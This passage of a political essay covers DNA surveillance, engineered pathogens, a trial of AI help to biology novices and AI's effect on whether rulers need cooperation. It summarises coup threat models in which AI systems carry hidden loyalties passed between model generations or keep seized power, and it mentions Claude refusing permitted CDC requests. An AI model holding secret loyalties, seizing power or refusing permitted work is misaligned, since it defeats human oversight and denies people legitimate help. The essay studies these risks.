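Because relatives share so much DNA, police can also use a sample from one man to help identify brothers and cousins who never gave one. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65. They took some of the samples during free health checks, which state media said 18.8 million people attended that year. In 2022 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated that police in Tibet had taken between 919,000 and 1.2 million DNA samples since 2016, covering a quarter to a third of the population.

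These numbers don't measure how much power the samples give the police, and nobody has measured this for DNA as Beraja and his colleagues did for facial recognition in China. A DNA database is less useful than cameras for watching a crowd, but it could be very useful for finding out who handled a leaflet. As with other kinds of surveillance, citizens have no comparable tool.

Even the liberating uses depended heavily on the state. American prisoners who want DNA tests usually need evidence held by the police or prosecutors, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that they have no constitutional right to test it. By 2013 every state had a law allowing such tests in at least some cases. In Argentina's search, some of the grown children did not want to know, but a 2009 law let judges order tests on their clothes or toothbrushes if they refused to give a sample.

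In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police could not keep the DNA of innocent people indefinitely. In response, Parliament changed the law, and by 2013 officials had deleted more than 1.7 million profiles. Nothing comparable has happened in Xinjiang or Tibet. The contrast supports the institutional view more clearly than most of the evidence on cameras does, because British police had the same technology and had already built their database when the court ruled against them.

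### Engineered pathogens

The parity between oppressive and liberating uses seems to fail completely for engineered pathogens. A rebel can aim a rifle at a soldier, but a contagious disease would spread to the rebel's own side and to people who had nothing to do with the fight. It is hard to think of anyone such a weapon could free. A weak country might use one to deter an invasion, but that would protect its rulers rather than its citizens.

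Governments have used biological research against their own people. In the 1980s, South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret programme called Project Coast. Its scientists later told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they had developed poisons to kill the government's opponents and had looked for a way to make Black people infertile without their knowledge.

The research behind such weapons can also do a great deal of good. On 11 January 2020 the virologist Zhang Yongzhen and his colleagues published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus without the Chinese government's permission. The authorities tried to punish the disclosure by closing his laboratory the next day for "rectification". The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of the sequence's release, and publishing it openly probably saved many lives.

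In Reason's debate on human enhancement, the moderator asked Bailey which biotechnology he feared, and he named pathogens made by "evil people". He thought the American government was wrong to respond with secrecy, and he wanted heavy support for defensive technologies that everyone could understand. His position resembles Buterin's programme of putting defence first. This approach works well for vaccines and disease monitoring, but instructions for making a weapon help attackers much more than defenders, and Bostrom's argument about easy mass destruction applies to them.

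### Whether AI helps novices

The people most likely to want such a weapon have so far lacked the skill to make one. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried and failed to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. Many researchers worry that AI could supply the missing skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone on tasks that modelled steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters.

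| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

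This is only partly reassuring. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which made the tasks easier than a real attempt in that respect. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but think more proficient users might have got better help from it.

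Even a small improvement could matter if many people tried, because a single success could kill an enormous number of people. Suppose 1,000 people tried to make a weapon and each had a one in 1,000 chance of success (both figures are invented). On average, one would succeed. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 would raise the average to 1.4, and multiplying it by 2.62 would raise it to about 2.6.

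The models in the trial are also out of date. Anthropic released one of them, Claude Opus 4, with extra safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The trial suggests that this precaution may have come early, but models have improved a great deal since. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as reaching its lower risk threshold, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

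These are a company's judgements of its own products. A libertarian might prefer them to a government's, but relying on them lets a few private firms decide how much risk everyone else will bear. A trial like Hong's with current models, more participants and better training would let outsiders check these judgements.

### Who decides, who is affected and what people can reverse

Biotechnology's political effects vary much more from one use to another than the argument between Bailey and Fukuyama implies:

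| Use | Who decides | Who is affected | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill | The woman | Mainly the woman | Yes, she can stop taking it |
| Forced sterilisation | The state | The woman | Rarely |
| Sex selection | Parents, often under family pressure | A whole generation | Not for that generation |
| Embryo screening | Parents | The child | No |
| DNA test to clear a prisoner | The prisoner, if the law allows it | Mainly the prisoner | It can itself reverse a conviction |
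| Mass DNA collection | The police | Those sampled and their relatives | Yes, if the state deletes the records |
| Releasing a pathogen | One attacker or government | Potentially everyone | No |

Bailey's case is strongest for the pill, because the woman who decides to take it lives with the result and can change her mind. It is also strong for a prisoner who wants a DNA test, because the state has been the main obstacle. Libertarians and their critics can both condemn forced sterilisation and mass DNA collection, but libertarians would need laws that bind the police, because leaving companies free to sell DNA kits does not stop the police from buying them.

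The case is much weaker for choices about embryos. Presumed consent is a good argument for avoiding a fatal disease, which almost nobody would want. It doesn't justify choosing a boy, because being a girl would not have harmed the child, and because much of the harm falls on other people when many parents make the same choice. A government could restrict sex selection where the sex ratio is becoming unbalanced and leave other choices about embryos to parents. That power would be far narrower than those of the agency Fukuyama proposed.

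## Artificial intelligence: whether rulers still need people's cooperation

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers, clerks and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Iran's government needed men willing to shoot, and China's needed doctors and local officials to enforce its one-child policy.

Guns, radio and cameras made each soldier or official more effective, but someone still had to operate them. AI may be able to do much of the work of soldiers and officials itself. There are already signs of this change. Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and language models can do the work of many censors. Both rulers and citizens can use AI, but freedom depends most on whether a government that uses it can rule without the cooperation of the people it governs.

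### Coups that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

Even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through society. A leader could end this dependence by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A head of state might, for example, push for military AI that puts his commands above the law. Strikes against his regime would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and he could eventually replace even his own allies.

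An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the law. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI companies pose the greatest risk of this. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the next, until a system that had it controlled weapons.

A few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to plan a coup, hack military robots or design weapons without relying on employees who might expose them. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

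A plot with fewer people is also easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is:

100 plotters: 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

5 plotters: 0.98⁵ ≈ 90 percent

One reply is that this is still some way off. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then. Models have improved a great deal since, but armies still consist mainly of people, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect large organisations to change slowly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup leader would have to trust the AI to seize power on his behalf and couldn't easily use people to control it, so the AI might keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but perhaps not a president who expects to go to prison after leaving office.

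Davidson and colleagues want companies to train AI to refuse to help with coups and to test it for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They also recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups. This last proposal is a limited version of the access claim, since it would prevent a monopoly without giving the systems to everyone. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

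### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if nobody planned it and no AI rebelled. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. Companies will replace workers with AI because competitors that do so can undercut them, and governments will do the same to save money.

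As people earn a smaller share of income, companies have less reason to produce what people want. A government that taxes AI companies and uses machines to keep order has less reason to listen to voters. AI companies can then spend their wealth on influencing politics, while AI produces more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Even rulers may follow AI advice that they can't evaluate.

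The best reply is that political power doesn't always depend on work. Most pensioners have no job and so can't strike, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. If AI made a country very rich, citizens could vote themselves a share of the money. This objection is strong as long as elections still decide who governs. But a president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials might not obey him if he stayed, and AI could remove that protection for everyone, including pensioners.

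People might also have AI assistants that warn them when they are losing influence. But a company or country that slows down to act on such warnings could fall behind competitors that don't.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government that gets most of its money from oil can neglect schools and hospitals because it doesn't need healthy, educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine fear that AI able to do most jobs would put many governments and companies in a similar position. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and later replace more senior people.

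Governments now depend heavily on people's earnings. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 from taxes on work. If a tenth of workers went on strike, it would lose $8 of that $100. If AI companies paid most of the tax and only $20 came from work, the government would lose $2 and could more easily ignore the strike.

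The evidence on oil is disputed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of the revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can prevent the curse. But even oil-rich rulers need soldiers and officials, and AI might do some of their work, so its effect could be larger than oil's.

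These works agree that rulers may need people less, but they disagree about who benefits and what to do:

| Work | Who gains power | Does anyone have to plan it? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | One person or a small group | Yes | Rules, audits and shared access to the strongest AI |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Possibly no human at all | No | Measuring human influence and protecting it |
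| *The Intelligence Curse* | Governments and companies that control AI | No | AI that helps workers, defensive technology and stronger democracy |

A country could adopt one remedy and remain exposed to the other dangers. For example, barring any one person from commanding the army's robots wouldn't stop companies from replacing their workers, and giving every citizen shares in AI companies wouldn't stop a president who controlled those robots. Drago and Laine's programme is close to d/acc and shares its weakness, which is that the defences may take too long to build.

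### Autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. If rulers granted rights because they needed soldiers, as the mass army argument holds, such weapons would remove one reason to grant them. Security forces would also find it harder to save a protest by refusing to shoot, as they did in Leipzig in 1989.

Rulers can benefit from AI even if they still need some people's cooperation. Suppose a government needs 10,000 soldiers to suppress a protest, but could do it with robots and 500 technicians. It can probably find 500 loyal technicians much more easily than 10,000 loyal soldiers, and it can afford to pay them well. For now, most military drones need operators and mechanics.

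The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers because they don't act out of fear or revenge. Soldiers' consciences are an unreliable safeguard, as the killings in Iran showed, and a robot that could never fire on unarmed people would protect protesters better than a frightened conscript would. But a government willing to order a massacre would also be willing to change the robot's software.

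### What citizens gain

Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies Orwell's rule to language models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025). In 2022 he thought ChatGPT looked like a tank, because only a few rich companies could build anything similar. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would be more like muskets, because more companies could build them and people could run useful models on their own computers.

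Citizens may gain more than governments from AI's expert help, because governments already employ lawyers, accountants and programmers, while a tenant facing eviction often has no lawyer. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour, ten hours of advice cost $3,000, far more than a month's subscription to a chatbot. The chatbot can't represent the tenant in court and may make mistakes, but for many people the alternative is no advice at all.

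AI also makes it easier to scrutinise a government. Suppose a local newspaper obtains 50,000 pages of spending records. At two minutes a page, one reporter would need about ten months of full-time work to read them. An AI model could sort them in a day and leave the reporter to check the suspicious ones. The newspaper still needs a legal right to the records and the freedom to publish what it finds.

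Better software security could protect people from government spyware as well as criminals. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs, which can rule out whole classes of flaws, once took experts years to write for a single complex program.

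However, finding software flaws is easier than getting them fixed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers fix a flaw, a government with similar AI might find and exploit it.

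### Similar models, unequal computing

One measure of citizens' access to AI is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the gap was about three months on 3 December. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

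A three-month gap makes little difference to someone checking a budget, because a model that could do this in September can still do it in December. It matters more in hacking, where one side may find a flaw before the other can fix it. The comparison also covers only publicly available models. Anthropic briefed senior US officials about Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. Officials may therefore be more than three months ahead of ordinary citizens.

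Even with the same model, people won't have equal power if some can run many more copies:

copies running at once = total computing power ÷ computing power per copy

Davidson and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate how large an AI workforce could become. They expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations per second available by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run:

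10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

Suppose a citizens' group has 8 AI chips and a government has 100,000, and each chip runs one copy of the same open-weight model. The government can run 12,500 times as many copies. The extra copies give it little advantage in understanding a new law, but a large one in reading everyone's messages or searching millions of programs for flaws.

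Computing power is very unevenly spread. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a major Chinese site is that far behind, volunteers with home computers have no hope of catching up. Epoch AI researchers also estimated in 2025 that private companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had tracked, up from 40 percent in 2019.

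Citizens can rent chips instead of owning them. A newspaper could rent a thousand for an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, which might be enough for an investigation. But the company renting them out could refuse, or a court could order it to hand over the records. Access to the models isn't guaranteed either. The best open-weight models come from China, and the US government restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so it could widen the gap.

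### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which once took many officers and clerks, or for fully autonomous weapons. Both uses bear directly on whether rulers need people's cooperation.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways it forbade to ordinary customers, including for offensive hacking. It had always ruled out the two disputed uses, although its limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

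In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a US senator that it bought phone location data, some of it from Americans, and didn't think it needed a warrant to do so. AI could combine many such purchases into a record of someone's life without the government breaking any law.

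On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

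Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026). After criticism, OpenAI said it would change the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, a manager at OpenAI, resigned over the deal.

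### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit opened the case on 2 April, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

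In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and applied a law about sabotage by adversaries too broadly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also pointed out that, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a Pentagon official had told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government says it will appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

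In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this court applied a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer wants, whatever their motive. Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon is already using, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will eventually need new versions. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

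Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling struck down the much wider ban.

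### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the government is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) holds that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to fight a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold technology or attach conditions to it can put an operation at risk without intending sabotage.

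The Pentagon also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case against Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that government lawyers argued AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like ordinary hardware.

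The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on it. The Pentagon's argument about accountability is still a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed it could do so. Amodei had offered to help with the switch. But the argument doesn't justify forbidding a company that makes army boots from using Claude to do its accounts.

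The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. But in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF objects to a few powerful people deciding in private contract talks how much surveillance Americans face. It criticizes Congress for leaving people "reliant on the whims of private companies" and calls for a law to protect their privacy.

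A law would answer AFPI's objection too, because elected legislators would set the limits. It would also bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the AI. But Congress has had years to pass the law EFF proposes and hasn't, while Anthropic could refuse immediately.

### Can a company refuse in a soldier's place?

A company's refusal is much easier to get around than a mutiny. A government facing a mutiny has to replace thousands of soldiers, but one that loses an AI supplier needs only one other company to agree. Suppose four companies could do the work and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is:

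0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent

OpenAI's agreement shows how quickly a replacement can appear, but the company's later promise about surveillance suggests that public criticism can make other companies adopt similar limits.

A soldier who refuses to shoot at a crowd can see what he is being ordered to do, but Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A contract was the only safeguard against forbidden uses, and if an officer had broken its rules, the company might never have found out.

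A model that refuses orders itself would be a closer substitute for a soldier. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the refusals. Developers could train military models to refuse to attack peaceful protesters or help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. But the developer would then decide which orders an army could carry out, a power much like the one the Pentagon objected to. Thousands of copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistake, unlike soldiers, who can reach different decisions.

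Governments still need the cooperation of the people who build AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a company that loses enough of its best engineers will struggle to serve any customer, including a government. But an AI company employs far fewer people than an army, and Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will eventually replace many of the company's engineers too.

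### What private control means for libertarians

The libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The case has clear appeal for libertarians because the state threatened a company for refusing to help it watch citizens. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse and then sue. If the government had developed Claude in its own laboratory, officials could have ordered the staff to remove the limits.

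But private control is a weak safeguard if another company will take the contract. Stanley notes that big companies have often accommodated authoritarian governments. Private control can also become a danger itself. If a company's hidden instructions controlled the army's robots, the usual libertarian point that a company can't imprison anyone would be little comfort.

Open-weight models create a further problem for the access claim. They free citizens from depending on a company that might spy on them or cut them off, but they also free the army from depending on a company that might refuse. The Pentagon could download a capable open-weight model, run it on its own computers and retrain it to remove any built-in refusals, in which case Anthropic's refusal would matter very little.

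A libertarian could answer that a company's refusal was never much protection, and that citizens gain more from open models than the state does. That is plausible for legal advice or checking a budget, but much less so for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, because the state has the databases, the weapons and far more computing power. For those uses, libertarians have good reason to join EFF in asking for laws that bind the government.

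### Signs that AI is favouring one side

Stanley suggests watching how expensive it is to train good models, whether people can run them on their own machines, and how well open-source research is doing. These are good measures of access, but they don't show whether rulers still need people. Several other changes would help to show this:

| What to watch | Sign that AI favours rulers | Sign that AI favours citizens |
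|---|---|---|
| Security forces | Governments survive mass refusals by soldiers or police | Such refusals still bring governments down |
| Public revenue | Taxes on work shrink, and strikers win fewer concessions | Strikers still win concessions, or citizens own a large share of AI |
| Open-weight models | The gap grows from months to years | The gap stays short, and good models run on cheap computers |
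| Computing power | A few companies and agencies hold a growing share | Universities, newspapers and small firms hold a growing share |
| Limits on government use | Officials can escape them by changing supplier | Legislatures pass them and courts enforce them |

No single sign would show whether rulers still need people's cooperation. Smaller armies needn't mean less freedom, since democracy spread after 1970 even as the great powers' armies shrank, but those governments still needed workers, taxpayers and officials. It would be far more worrying if a government came to need fewer soldiers, workers, taxpayers and officials all at once and also began to ignore strikes and lost elections.
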